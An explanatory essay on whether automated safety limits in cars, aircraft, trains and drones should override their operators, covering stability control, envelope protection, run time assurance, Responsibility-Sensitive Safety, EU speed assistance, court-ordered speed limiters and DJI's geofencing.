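# Whether automated safety limits should override the commands of pilots and drivers

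## How machines limit what pilots and drivers can command

Automated devices restrict what the operator of an aircraft, car, train or drone can make it do. "Operator" here means a pilot, driver or remote pilot. An engine computer cuts the fuel when a driver revs too high. An airliner's flight computers block a pull on the stick that would make the wings lose lift, and a railway's trackside equipment brakes a train that has passed a red signal. A safety limit is a boundary on speed, attitude (the vehicle's tilt against the horizon), load, position or a similar quantity that a machine enforces while the vehicle is in use.

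Safety engineers have long disagreed about whether designers should block every state they judge dangerous or let the operator use any control at any time. *Operator or Automation?*, an episode of the system safety podcast DisasterCast, calls this the "Question of Final Authority" and finds it in road speed limits, railway signals, temperature limits on military engines, the protections built into aircraft, and the pumps that deliver drugs to hospital patients.

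### Command and intention

A command is the input an operator gives the controls, such as a quarter turn of the steering wheel, and an intention is the result the operator wants, such as staying on the road through a bend. The command usually achieves the intention, but not when the vehicle stops responding as the operator has learned to expect.

Electronic stability control, which nearly every recent car has, is one way a machine limits what a driver can command. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, made it compulsory on new light vehicles in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007). The rule explains that in everyday driving a car's heading changes in proportion to the movement of the steering wheel, with hardly any delay, and that an average driver has no experience of anything else. Above a sideways acceleration of about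 half a g (half the acceleration of gravity) on dry road, the response is no longer proportional and can lag. Either the rear of the car slides outward and the car spins, or the front slides and the car goes too straight. A very skilled driver can often catch a spin by countersteering, which means briefly turning the wheel away from the intended direction, but NHTSA thought an average driver in a panic was unlikely to do this. A driver who instead steers in the intended direction has the right aim but gives the opposite of the command needed to achieve it.

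To close this gap, the system uses sensors to measure the steering angle, speed, sideways acceleration and yaw rate, which is how fast the car rotates when seen from above. The steering angle and speed indicate the driver's intended heading. A car moving at speed *v* with sideways acceleration *a* follows a circle of radius *r* = *v*²/*a*, and to stay on that circle it must rotate at *v*/*r*, or *a*/*v*. NHTSA's illustration is a car following a circle painted on a parking lot. If the car takes ten seconds to go halfway round, it yaws at 18 degrees per second. At twice the speed, it yaws at 36 degrees per second and its sideways acceleration is four times as great. When the measured yaw rate diverges from the computed one, the driver is beginning to lose control, perhaps before feeling it.

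The computer then brakes one wheel. In a left-hand bend, it brakes the right front wheel if the car is rotating too fast and the left rear wheel if the car is rotating too slowly. The uneven drag turns the car back towards the course the driver is steering. The system also cuts engine power and can brake the other wheels. The driver has not commanded any of this and may still be pressing the accelerator, so the system overrides the accelerator in order to follow the steering. Near the limit of grip, more steering produces little more rotation, even in expert hands. Braking a single wheel still turns the car, but drivers have no pedal for braking wheels individually.

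NHTSA's compliance test also requires the car to respond to the driver's steering. A steering machine swerves a car that is coasting at 50 miles per hour, then returns the wheel to straight ahead. The yaw rate must fall to no more than 35 per cent of its peak one second later, and to no more than 20 per cent after 1.75 seconds. A car that barely responded to its steering would easily meet these limits, so the agency added a minimum distance that the car must move sideways.

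In *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, Webb (2025) compared the same car models just before and just after their makers made electronic stability control standard, using a national sample of US police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015. After adjusting for speed and body type, she estimated that the system reduced the risk of a single-vehicle rollover by 47.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 16 to 67 per cent). This figure covers rollovers that begin the crash, including those in which a kerb or ditch trips the car. Webb had to leave out about half the vehicles because the records gave no travel speed. The evidence that the system helps looks sound, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

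Electronic stability control cannot add grip, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still drift off the road, though without spinning. It also does not help a driver who is drowsy or looking elsewhere. The system takes the driver's intended direction only from the steering wheel, and if the wheel points at a ditch, it helps the car go there. A machine that had to work out whether the driver meant to brake or swerve, or had noticed the obstacle at all, would be guessing at much more.

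### Stall, flight envelope and fly-by-wire

The gap between command and intention can be even wider in aircraft, for aerodynamic reasons. The FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), the US aviation regulator's guidance for airlines, defines the angle of attack as the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the wing or the aeroplane. This differs from the angle between the nose and the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking with its nose level meets the air from below, so its angle of attack may be large.

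As the angle of attack increases, the wing produces more lift, up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls, losing lift. This kind of stall has nothing to do with the engines. Pilots use "stall speed" as a proxy for the critical angle because a slower wing needs a larger angle to carry the same weight. But an aircraft can stall at any altitude and any airspeed, as Aero Crew News' *Stall Recognition and Extended Envelope Training for Pilots* notes, because stalling depends only on the angle of attack.

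Pilots normally stop a descent by pulling back on the control to raise the nose. In a stall, pulling back keeps the angle of attack too large, so the aircraft keeps falling. One sign the FAA uses to identify a full stall is that the pilot holds the control fully back for two seconds, but the nose rises no further and the descent continues. The most important step in recovery is to reduce the angle of attack, which usually means pushing the nose down even though the aircraft is already losing height.

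Stall is one edge of the flight envelope, the range of speed, angle, load and attitude within which an aircraft is designed to fly. Flying too fast or pulling up too hard can overload the structure. Airliners are typically designed for loads of up to 2.5 g, or 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. At high enough altitude, the air is too thin for the aircraft to climb further. These limits also vary; a heavier aircraft, for example, stalls at a higher speed.

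Fly-by-wire made it practical for a machine to keep an aircraft within many of these limits at once. In older designs, cables, rods and hydraulics connect the pilot's controls to the hinged surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which work out how to move the surfaces. Many of these systems treat the position of the stick as a request for a result, such as a certain rate of roll. Like the systems that correct a skid, they separate the command from the intention, but they do so throughout the flight. Adding a limit takes little extra machinery because the computer already controls the surfaces and can simply carry out less than the pilot asked for. Engineers call this envelope protection.

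According to the FAA, aircraft with envelope protection have generally had fewer stall accidents and incidents, but some still occur. These typically happen after the protections fail and the pilot has to fly with degraded controls. The pilot then needs a skill that is rarely used when the protections are working, and the FAA wants airlines to train for this situation.

### A ladder of intervention

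Machines can interfere with a command more or less strongly, and it helps to set the possibilities out as a ladder.

The least forceful intervention is a warning, which leaves the pilot's command unchanged. A stick shaker, for example, uses a motor to rattle the control column as the angle of attack nears the stall, to give the pilot time to change the command.

The next level of intervention is a soft limit, which makes the control heavier as the vehicle approaches the boundary. The resistance warns the pilot or driver, who can still go past the limit by deliberately pushing harder or persisting.

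A machine can also limit a command by carrying it out only up to a boundary. A car's rev limiter, for example, cuts the fuel or spark above a preset engine speed, however far down the driver holds the accelerator. Fly-by-wire limits on the angle of attack work similarly, and they are hard limits if the pilot cannot exceed them while the system is working normally. But even a hard limit acts only on what it controls. A driver who changes down too early at speed forces the engine past its limit through the wheels and gearbox, and cutting the fuel does not prevent that.

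At a higher level of intervention, the machine acts without a command from the pilot or driver. A stick pusher lowers an aircraft's nose at or near the stall by moving the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that controls the nose's pitch up or down. On an aircraft that also has a stick shaker, the shaker is meant to activate first, while the pilot can still prevent the stall. The FAA counts activation of the pusher as a full stall. Automatic emergency braking is the equivalent in cars. Stability control falls somewhere between this level and the one below, because it brakes without a request but does so to help the car follow the driver's steering.

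The strictest type of limit prevents the vehicle from starting. An alcohol interlock keeps the engine off until the driver gives an acceptable breath sample. It tests the driver, whereas less strict devices respond to what the vehicle is doing.

The ladder ranks limits by how much of the operator's command they leave in effect, not by how dangerous they are. A limit that keeps a car from starting is usually harmless because the car stays parked, while a stick pusher that activates by mistake close to the ground could kill everyone on board.

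### Two directions of "override"

People use the word "override" in two opposite senses, which causes much confusion. In the DisasterCast episode, the operator overrides the machine, as when a doctor exceeds the dose that a pump is set to allow, or railway staff get round a signal interlocking to move a train out of danger. Elsewhere, the machine overrides the pilot. To distinguish the two, we can say that a machine *overrules* an operator when it alters, rejects or replaces the operator's command, and that an operator *releases* a safety limit by deliberately lifting it.

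Stability control overrides the accelerator in a bend, but many cars also have an "ESC Off" switch that lets the driver turn the system off beforehand. NHTSA permits the switch because drivers sometimes have good reason to use it, such as when the car is stuck in sand or gravel, has snow chains on, or is on a race track. The system must return to full function each time the driver starts the car, except in certain low-speed off-road gears, and a light in the driver's view must stay on while the system is off.

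Armed forces use a switch called a "battle short", which lets a crew temporarily run an engine past its temperature limits in combat or an emergency. A soft limit needs no such switch, because a pilot or driver can override it by applying more force to the controls.

### From train stops to fighter jets

Railways were early to let a machine overrule the operator. On the New York subway, which opened in 1904, an arm beside the track stayed raised while the signal was red. If a train passed the signal, the arm struck a valve on the train that applied the brakes. The device responded only to whether a train passed that point while the signal was red, so it needed no computer and did not have to estimate what the driver intended.

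Stick pushers spread in the 1960s with jets such as the Hawker Siddeley Trident, which had tailplanes mounted high on the fin. In a deep stall, disturbed air from the wings could surround the tailplane and leave the pilot unable to lower the nose. A late or misread warning might therefore be fatal, which gave designers a reason to have an automatic system push the control column forward.

The Airbus A320, which entered airline service in 1988, was the first airliner with full envelope protection in its flight-control software. Cars followed with stability control. About 29 per cent of new US light vehicles had it in model year 2006, and NHTSA's rule called for nearly all to have it by model year 2012. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with a system that takes control and flies the aircraft clear when it is about to hit the ground.

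These later machines have to calculate a great deal that the subway's arm did not. The F-16's system, for example, must predict where the aircraft is going and what the ground looks like there, and either prediction can be wrong.

### The two opposing arguments

The argument for leaving the final decision to operators is that they are on the scene and may see something no designer foresaw. They also have to answer for what happens, and it seems wrong to hold people responsible for an outcome while denying them the power to decide it.

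The argument for automated safety limits is that a pilot or driver can make a fatal error faster than anyone else can notice it. A machine that acts directly on the controls may be the only thing quick enough to prevent the harm.

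## Safety limits as properties of the vehicle and its surroundings

Both arguments assume that a line separates safe commands from dangerous ones. Control engineers can draw that line mathematically, and it appears to depend only on the vehicle and the road or air around it. If so, designers can set a safety limit without considering how skilled, tired or frightened the operator is.

### Constraint set, safe set and viability kernel

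The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) sets out the mathematics of machines that check each command before carrying it out. It describes a vehicle by its state, a list of numbers such as its position and speed. Each safety requirement is a function of the state that must never fall below zero. For example, if two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, the function is the distance between them in metres minus 30. The constraint set contains every state that meets all the requirements at a given moment.

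A vehicle can be in the constraint set and still be unable to avoid leaving it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so it doesn't yet violate any requirement. But it will reach the wall in about 14 milliseconds, and to stop in the remaining space it would have to decelerate at nearly 170 g.

A safe set is a part of the constraint set that the vehicle never leaves once inside, provided that a particular controller is in charge. Mathematicians call this property set invariance. Staying inside a safe set can therefore serve as a safety invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment, whoever or whatever gives the commands. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety in this sense is "not defined in absence of a controller". For example, the same car on the same road has a larger safe set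 under a controller that brakes hard than under one that brakes gently.

The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve with the vehicle's actual brakes, engine and control surfaces. From any state inside the kernel, at least one course of action keeps the vehicle from harm for all later time, while even the best driver cannot avoid eventual harm from a state outside it. The car at the wall is in the constraint set but outside the kernel. Hobbs and colleagues call such a state an "inevitable" collision state.

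### Braking for an obstacle

For a car heading straight at a wall, the kernel is simple enough to work out by hand. A car that brakes at a steady rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*). If *t* seconds pass before the brakes act, the car travels a further *vt* at full speed. When braking is the only way out, the car is safe if its distance *d* from the obstacle satisfies

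*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

With no delay, this is the same boundary that Hobbs and colleagues derive. At a distance *d*, the car can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2*ad*).

The table gives the distance needed at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), rounded down to the metre. Good tyres achieve a deceleration of roughly 8 m/s² on dry tarmac. The 4 m/s² figure represents a slippery road, and 1.5 m/s² is close to the deceleration on ice. The 0.2-second delay represents a machine's reaction time, and the 1.5-second delay represents that of a person, who has to notice the obstacle and move a foot.

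| Deceleration | Braking alone | With 0.2 s delay | With 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | 62 m | 101 m |
| 4 m/s² | 112 m | 118 m | 157 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 300 m | 306 m | 345 m |

At this speed the road surface matters far more than whether a person or a machine is driving. Going from dry tarmac to ice adds 244 metres, while replacing the machine with the person adds 39. Delay matters relatively more in town, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance travelled during the delay grows only in proportion to speed. At 10 metres per second on a dry road, the car needs about 6 metres to brake, and a delay of 1.5 seconds adds another 15.

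### The case for one limit for every operator

These definitions suggest a short argument:

1. Whether a vehicle can still avoid a crash depends on how it moves, on what its brakes, engine and control surfaces can do, and on its surroundings.
2. None of these changes when a different operator takes the controls.
3. So the limit should be the same for a novice, an expert and a computer.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend building the safety check so that it works the same way whether the command comes from a person, a conventional autopilot or a neural network. Engineers can then replace the source of the commands without verifying the check again.

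*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, called Guardrails, designed for both human and computer pilots. In September 2024, a human pilot tested it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, by deliberately trying to exceed limits on altitude, position and load. The system completed all 14 test points, with small overshoots of the load limit. A computer can also fly the VISTA, but none did in these tests, so they support the idea of a common limit for both kinds of pilot only as it applies to human commands.

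A check like this can ignore the operator's skill because the machine can still rescue the vehicle after any command it allows. Before passing on a command, the machine calculates whether its own escape maneuver would still work afterwards. If it would, even a foolish command can go through, whether it comes from a novice or an expert.

The two premises hold for the viability kernel. The tyres can grip equally well whether the driver is an expert or a novice. But the conclusion is about the limit that a designer builds into the vehicle, so we also have to assume that this limit follows the edge of the kernel, which it rarely does in practice.

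### When a person has to respond

A warning prevents a crash only if it comes early enough for the driver to act on it. On the dry road at 30 metres per second, an automatic brake with a delay of 0.2 seconds can wait until the car is 62 metres from the obstacle. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react must be warned at least 101 metres away, and one who needs 2.5 seconds at least 131 metres away. The kernel is the same in all three cases.

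The driver may also brake less hard than the car could. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) propose rules for automated cars that would allow a shorter response time and a higher assumed braking rate for a robotic car than for one with a human driver. The operator therefore affects both terms of the braking formula when the operator must brake.

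This objection defeats the argument for warnings, and for soft limits to the extent that they work as warnings. It is much weaker against a hard limit that the machine enforces by itself, because a machine that brakes without help needs to allow only for its own delay.

Even when a limit is physical, designers may consult operators about how late a machine should act. Before the F-16's automatic ground-collision system entered service, a 1995 study measured when pilots diving at the ground felt that an aggressive recovery should begin. Engineers used the results to set a 1.5-second criterion. According to Hobbs and colleagues, they counted an automatic recovery as nuisance-free if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the moment at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. Physics fixes the last moment at which a recovery can work, but the engineers asked pilots how much earlier it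 could begin without getting in their way.

### The chosen escape

Engineers can seldom calculate the whole viability kernel of a real vehicle, because the calculation must cover every combination of position, speed, attitude and other variables, and it soon becomes too large as variables are added. Hobbs and colleagues describe a common alternative. The designer chooses a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking or a pull-up, and a small backup set of states that are clearly safe indefinitely, such as a car stopped off the carriageway or an aeroplane circling in clear air. While the vehicle is moving, the computer repeatedly simulates the manoeuvre from the state that the next command would produce. If the simulated path breaks no requirement and ends in the backup set, the computer allows the command.

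The method simulates only a few seconds of motion, yet it guarantees safety for all later time because the vehicle can remain in the backup set indefinitely. However, it checks only one or a few escape manoeuvres, so it excludes every state from which only a different action would have worked.

A car can sometimes swerve around an obstacle that is too close to brake for. Suppose that a car at 30 metres per second has to move 2 metres sideways to miss a stationary obstacle, and that its tyres can provide 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration. It can accelerate sideways for half a second and cancel that motion in another half second, covering about 30 metres of road. Stopping would take about 56 metres. If the next lane is empty, a driver between 30 and 56 metres from the obstacle can still avoid it, but a system that can only brake would treat a collision as unavoidable. If the system then braked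 hard, it could use up the grip needed for the swerve. It would have overruled a safe command, which is a false intervention.

This figure ignores delay and overstates what most drivers could do, since few people could steer so exactly. But an expert might sometimes do it, and the claim about novices and experts is weakest in such cases. Expertise can let a driver use parts of the kernel that the machine's backup manoeuvre leaves out, although it does not enlarge the kernel. One remedy is to give the machine more manoeuvres. The F-16's ground-collision system has only one, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine.

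Guardrails uses a level 180-degree turn as its backup for a geofence, a line on the map that the aircraft must not cross. Singletary and colleagues give the radius of such a turn as *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *V* is the airspeed, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *φ* is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second, a bank of 60 degrees gives a radius of about 2,350 metres and a bank of 75 degrees about 1,090. An aircraft flying straight at the fence has to start turning at least one radius away, so it needs more than twice as much room at the gentler bank. In the altitude tests, too, Guardrails began to act relatively far from the floor. The designers suggest that better backup manoeuvres, or a different way of blending the pilot's commands with the machine's, would give the pilot more freedom there.

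### What the machine assumes about grip and wind

The simulation is only as accurate as its model of the vehicle. Guardrails treats the aircraft as a single point, takes the angle of attack to be zero and neglects wind. In the turn at 75 degrees of bank, the aircraft needs about 8.6 seconds to turn parallel to the fence. A wind of 20 metres per second towards the fence would carry it about 170 metres further in that time. Singletary and colleagues say their assurances are "predicated on the choice of model". In their flights, the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g when the pilot pulled hard, because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the model.

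Cars have a worse problem with grip, which they may not be able to measure until the tyres begin to slide. If the designer assumes that the car can decelerate at 8 m/s², automatic braking might begin 62 metres from an obstacle. On a road that allows only 4 m/s², the car would then hit the obstacle at about 21 metres per second, or 76 km/h. If the designer instead assumes ice everywhere, the system will begin to brake at 306 metres even on a dry road, which drivers would not tolerate.

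*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) raises this difficulty for automated cars. A car needs a much longer following distance on an icy hill than on a flat dry road, so people are unlikely to want one that assumes the worst case everywhere. The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into many small regions, each with strict bounds on quantities such as grip and slope, and proving the car safe within each region. This makes the limit less cautious on good roads, but the car must then detect which region it is in.

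Engineers can also add the uncertainty to the model. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, a disturbance such as a gust may take any value within a stated range, and the vehicle must stay in the safe set whichever value occurs. A wider range protects against more surprises and leaves a smaller safe set. Someone has to choose the range, and a gust outside it voids the guarantee. A limit on a heavily loaded lorry needs a similar allowance for its mass and the state of its brakes. (A sensor that has failed outright is a separate problem.)

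The limit in use therefore depends on a designer's estimate of the vehicle and its surroundings as well as on the physical facts, and that estimate can allow the operator too much freedom or too little. None of this is a reason to set different limits for different operators, because wind and ice are the same for all of them.

### Assumptions about other road users

Unlike a wall, other drivers move, and nobody can calculate what they will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, give the example of a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway, which can do nothing to ensure that none of them hits it. If safety meant avoiding a collision whatever anyone else did, a car would have to stay parked to be safe.

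Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules designed so that a car never causes an accident, rather than never being in one, and makes allowance for other people's reasonable mistakes. It is meant as a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The rules formalise five common-sense principles, including that a driver should not hit someone from behind and that "right-of-way is given, not taken".

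For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

*v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*a*<sub>acc</sub>*ρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *ρa*<sub>acc</sub>)²/(2*b*<sub>r</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>f</sub>),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula allows for the worst the rear car may do during its response time *ρ*, which is to accelerate at *a*<sub>acc</sub>. After that it must brake at *b*<sub>r</sub> or harder. The last term is the distance that the front car covers while stopping, on the assumption that it brakes no harder than *b*<sub>f</sub>. Without the front car's motion and the extra acceleration, this is the braking formula for the wall.

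When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make what the rules call a proper response, here braking at the required rate once the response time has passed. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how this response can serve as a backup manoeuvre. A monitor hands control to the proper response when the distance becomes unsafe and hands it back when the distance is safe again by a margin.

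The proof that the rear car never hits the front one starts from the fact that the distance must become unsafe before a collision. At that moment there is just enough room for the proper response to work, so the rear car either regains a safe distance or stops without touching the car ahead. The same reasoning applies each time the distance becomes unsafe again.

The distance the rear car needs depends heavily on *b*<sub>f</sub>, the assumed maximum braking of the front car. For example, two cars might be travelling at 30 metres per second, with the rear car possibly accelerating at 2 m/s² during a half-second response time and then braking at 4 m/s². The safe distance is about 23 metres if the front car will brake no harder than 4 m/s², about 79 metres if it may brake at 8 m/s², and about 135 metres if it might stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that if the front car brakes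 harder than the assumed maximum, the proof no longer holds and the cars may crash. They also note that allowing for every possibility would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

Guaranteeing no collisions at all is even more demanding. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that the proof requires every road user, including the car in question, to meet certain constraints. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the method to cars with human drivers, using a system that brakes early and gradually, but its guarantees also depend on everyone complying, and real drivers often do not. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the approach, treats a full proof of safety for automated driving as a goal that needs further work.

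So the word "surroundings" in the first premise includes both physical conditions and a view of how other people may be expected to behave, which can differ between countries and change over time. A regulator could still set a common limit by applying one such view to every operator, but the vehicle's braking performance alone would not justify that limit.

### Which harms count

The constraint set starts with someone's list of what must not happen. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which uses formal proof to check the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, notes that the rules define safety as avoiding collisions. A bus that obeys them perfectly may still brake hard enough to hurt a standing passenger, because no constraint covers passengers.

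The load limit on the X-62 shows how a choice of this kind affects the rest of the calculation. Singletary and colleagues held the load between 0.2 and 4 g for the pilot's comfort and safety. An F-16 can pull far more. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. In a level turn, the load in g is 1/cos *φ*, so a limit of 4 g allows a bank of about 75 degrees and, at 200 metres per second, a radius of about 1,050 metres. At 9 g the radius would be about 460 metres. The pilot's physical tolerance therefore affects how close the aircraft may come to the fence. The limit depends on who is in the aircraft, who is often, but not always, the person commanding it. If a computer flew the same aircraft, the reason for the 4 g limit would remain with a passenger on board but disappear with nobody on board.

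Constraints can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues consider an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. A system with a separate module for each danger may avoid the ground first and cross the fence as a result. They say that whether this is acceptable depends on the situation. A system that considers both together might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar conflict where two roads merge. A car's proper response to one neighbour can be to go straight on, while its proper response to another is to follow the curve of the other road. They deal with this by rewriting the definitions for roads that cross or join and by taking account of right of way.

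Better definitions or a different manoeuvre can remove some of these conflicts. In others, every available action breaks a constraint, as when a driver can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a parked car. The vehicle is then outside the viability kernel, which can't be used to choose the next action because it only separates states from which every violation can be avoided from those where at least one can't. Hobbs and colleagues mention a method for choosing the action that does the least damage once a collision is inevitable. To use it, designers have to put numbers on the damage in advance, deciding how a dented car compares with an injured person, or a crossed boundary with a greater risk of hitting the ground. An operator who disagrees with their ranking may understand the physics but rank the harms differently.

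## Limits tied to the law or to the condition of the operator

A car doing 55 km/h on an empty street with a 50 km/h limit breaks the law, although it may be well inside the safe set and able to avoid every crash. The legal limit is only loosely connected to the boundary of the safe set. By the braking formula, a car that breaks the same limit at 70 km/h on dry tarmac needs about 24 metres to stop, while one that obeys it at 50 km/h on ice needs about 64 metres.

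Speed limits and no-fly zones are legal rules that apply to a place. They can apply even where the vehicle is in no added danger, since a drone is no more likely to fall over a prison yard than over a field. Other limits, such as alcohol interlocks, depend on the operator's condition. Crossing either kind of limit may make harm more likely but often causes none, so these limits need a justification beyond the physics of the vehicle.

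A driver may not see the reasons for a legal limit. Planners may have set a low limit because of a school round the bend, and pedestrians judge whether they can cross partly by how fast cars usually go there. A limit that everyone keeps to also makes traffic easier to predict. However, legislatures write rules in advance for typical cases and expect police and courts to use judgment in other cases, whereas a machine enforces the rules without that judgment.

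### Speed assistance in European cars

Intelligent speed assistance uses a camera that reads road signs, a digital map or both to determine the legal limit, and then warns the driver or slows the car. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) made it compulsory. The requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars sold since July 2024, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*.

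Under the regulation, drivers must be able to exceed the speed the system prompts them to keep to. They must also be able to switch the system off, though it comes back on each time they start the car.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules and lets manufacturers choose among several kinds of feedback. Some systems flash a symbol and, if the driver keeps speeding, add a sound or make the accelerator vibrate or push back. The second warning comes after six seconds if the car is slightly over the limit and after three if it is at least 30 per cent over. Other systems make the accelerator push back within 1.5 seconds, without a flashing symbol. The most forceful option, a speed control function, cuts engine power.

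Speed control is a soft limit that the driver can override by pressing the accelerator harder. The manufacturer may not make flooring the pedal the only way to override it, unless the driver has chosen that setting. After an override, the function stays suspended until, for example, the car slows to the speed limit or enters a zone with a lower one.

The accuracy standard helps explain why the rules are so permissive. In a test drive on real roads, the system must have the correct limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance, and for at least 80 per cent on each of three types of road. It does not have to allow for the weather, the time of day or a trailer. In France, the usual motorway limit falls from 130 to 110 km/h in rain, but a system that ignores the weather would still apply the 130 limit. A recital to the EU regulation, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, lists false warnings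 and bad weather among the reasons for letting drivers switch the system off. Because a system can pass with the wrong limit for 10 per cent of the distance, a hard limit would sometimes hold a car at town speed on a fast road.

Soft limits can still change how people drive. In British field trials between 2004 and 2006, researchers at the University of Leeds gave 79 drivers cars with a speed limiter that they could override. Each person drove for a month without the limiter, four months with it and a final month without it. Frank Lai and Oliver Carsten found that the limiter cut excessive speeding and made speeds more uniform. Because 79 drivers have far too few crashes to measure the effect on accidents directly, they and a colleague later used the speed data to predict that such systems could prevent up to 33 per cent of accidents on urban roads.

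The trials also showed the weakness of a limit that drivers can override. Drivers tended to override it on the roads where it was perhaps most needed, and those who stood to gain most from it overrode it the most.

Annoying feedback makes drivers more likely to switch a system off. In its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, opposed sound warnings, citing a survey by the car manufacturers' association in which drivers would be 90 per cent likely to switch off an audible system. The final rules allow the sound but cap it at five seconds. ETSC says in *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* that drivers prefer systems that cut engine power, and that these are also the most effective. If so, a stronger intervention may protect more drivers than a milder one, because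 fewer of them turn it off.

### Speed limiters for convicted drivers

Some American states have gone further for people with a record of dangerous speeding. Virginia's speed limiter programme took effect on 1 July 2026. *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (Boleman, 2026) describes a GPS device beside the steering wheel that holds the car to the posted limit.

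The Virginia General Assembly's *HB 2096* (2025) lets a judge order a speed-limiting device for 60 days to six months after a conviction for reckless driving, which includes driving at least 20 mph over the limit or above 85 mph. If the driver exceeded 100 mph, the judge must order the device unless the court suspends the licence instead. Street racers can be ordered to use one for six months to two years. Drivers under an order must fit a device to every vehicle they own and may not drive a vehicle without one. Tampering with the device is a crime, and it records attempts to bypass it.

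Washington State passed a similar law in 2025, which takes effect on 1 January 2029. Axios' *Speed-limiting tech coming for high-risk drivers in Washington* (2025) explains that it will apply to people with suspended licences who want to drive again straight away. Boleman reports that Maryland's law was due to start as a pilot programme in October 2026, that the District of Columbia already requires limiters after some convictions, and that Georgia's governor vetoed a bill aimed at street racers.

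Speed played a part in 410 of Virginia's 918 road deaths in 2024, according to WTVR's *Virginia law allows judges to install speed-limiting tech in cars of drivers* (2026). Some of those crashes would still have caused harm at the legal speed, and some of the drivers had no conviction that would have put a limiter in their car. In mid-July 2026 Boleman could not yet confirm that any judge had enrolled a driver, so the case for Virginia's programme rests on trials elsewhere and on the comparison with alcohol interlocks.

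The case for a limiter also depends on the alternative. The Virginia DMV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)* presents the limiter as a way for drivers to keep a restricted licence when the state might otherwise suspend their licence completely. A suspended driver may lose a job, or may drive anyway without a limiter. Even a hard limit leaves the driver with more freedom than a full suspension.

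A road's speed limit applies to everyone, but under these laws only some drivers lose the ability to break it. In most cases a court decides who loses it, after a trial or a guilty plea, and the driver can dispute the evidence. The decision is based on past conduct, so the car does not have to assess the driver on each trip.

### Drone no-fly zones

DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, enforced location-based limits more strictly than European carmakers do. Its geofencing system, introduced in 2013, used GPS to compare a drone's position with a map of restricted areas. Fortune (2015) reported that the system would warn the user and then prevent the drone from entering a restricted area.

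In January 2025, DJI replaced these blocks with warnings in the United States, after doing the same in several European countries a year earlier. DJI (2025) said the change placed "control back in the hands of the drone operators". In a follow-up post, the company explained that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible and had never required geofencing. It added that its map of airport zones differed from the official American one, so a pilot could have the regulator's permission to fly and still face a block.

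That pilot then had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request, even though the FAA could approve the flight almost instantly. DJI pointed out that this delayed public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. The mismatch also affected European pilots. *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA*, published by benchmark.pl, describes drones that would not take off even though they were outside any official restricted zone.

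DJI's claim that the system had always been an educational tool is less convincing, because a map with warnings would have been enough to educate pilots, and blocking flights also enforced the rules. Videomaker's *DJI explains why it dropped no-fly zones* reports a better point from Adam Welsh, DJI's head of policy, who said that people could disable the blocks quite easily and that the blocks were never going to stop a bad actor. But the blocks mainly protected against pilots who did not know where they were allowed to fly, which is a separate problem from people who set out to do harm.

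Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, criticised the change for this reason. He expected it to matter most among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. A warning may be enough for beginners who read it, but those who dismiss it, as people do with most messages on their phones, lose the protection of a block.

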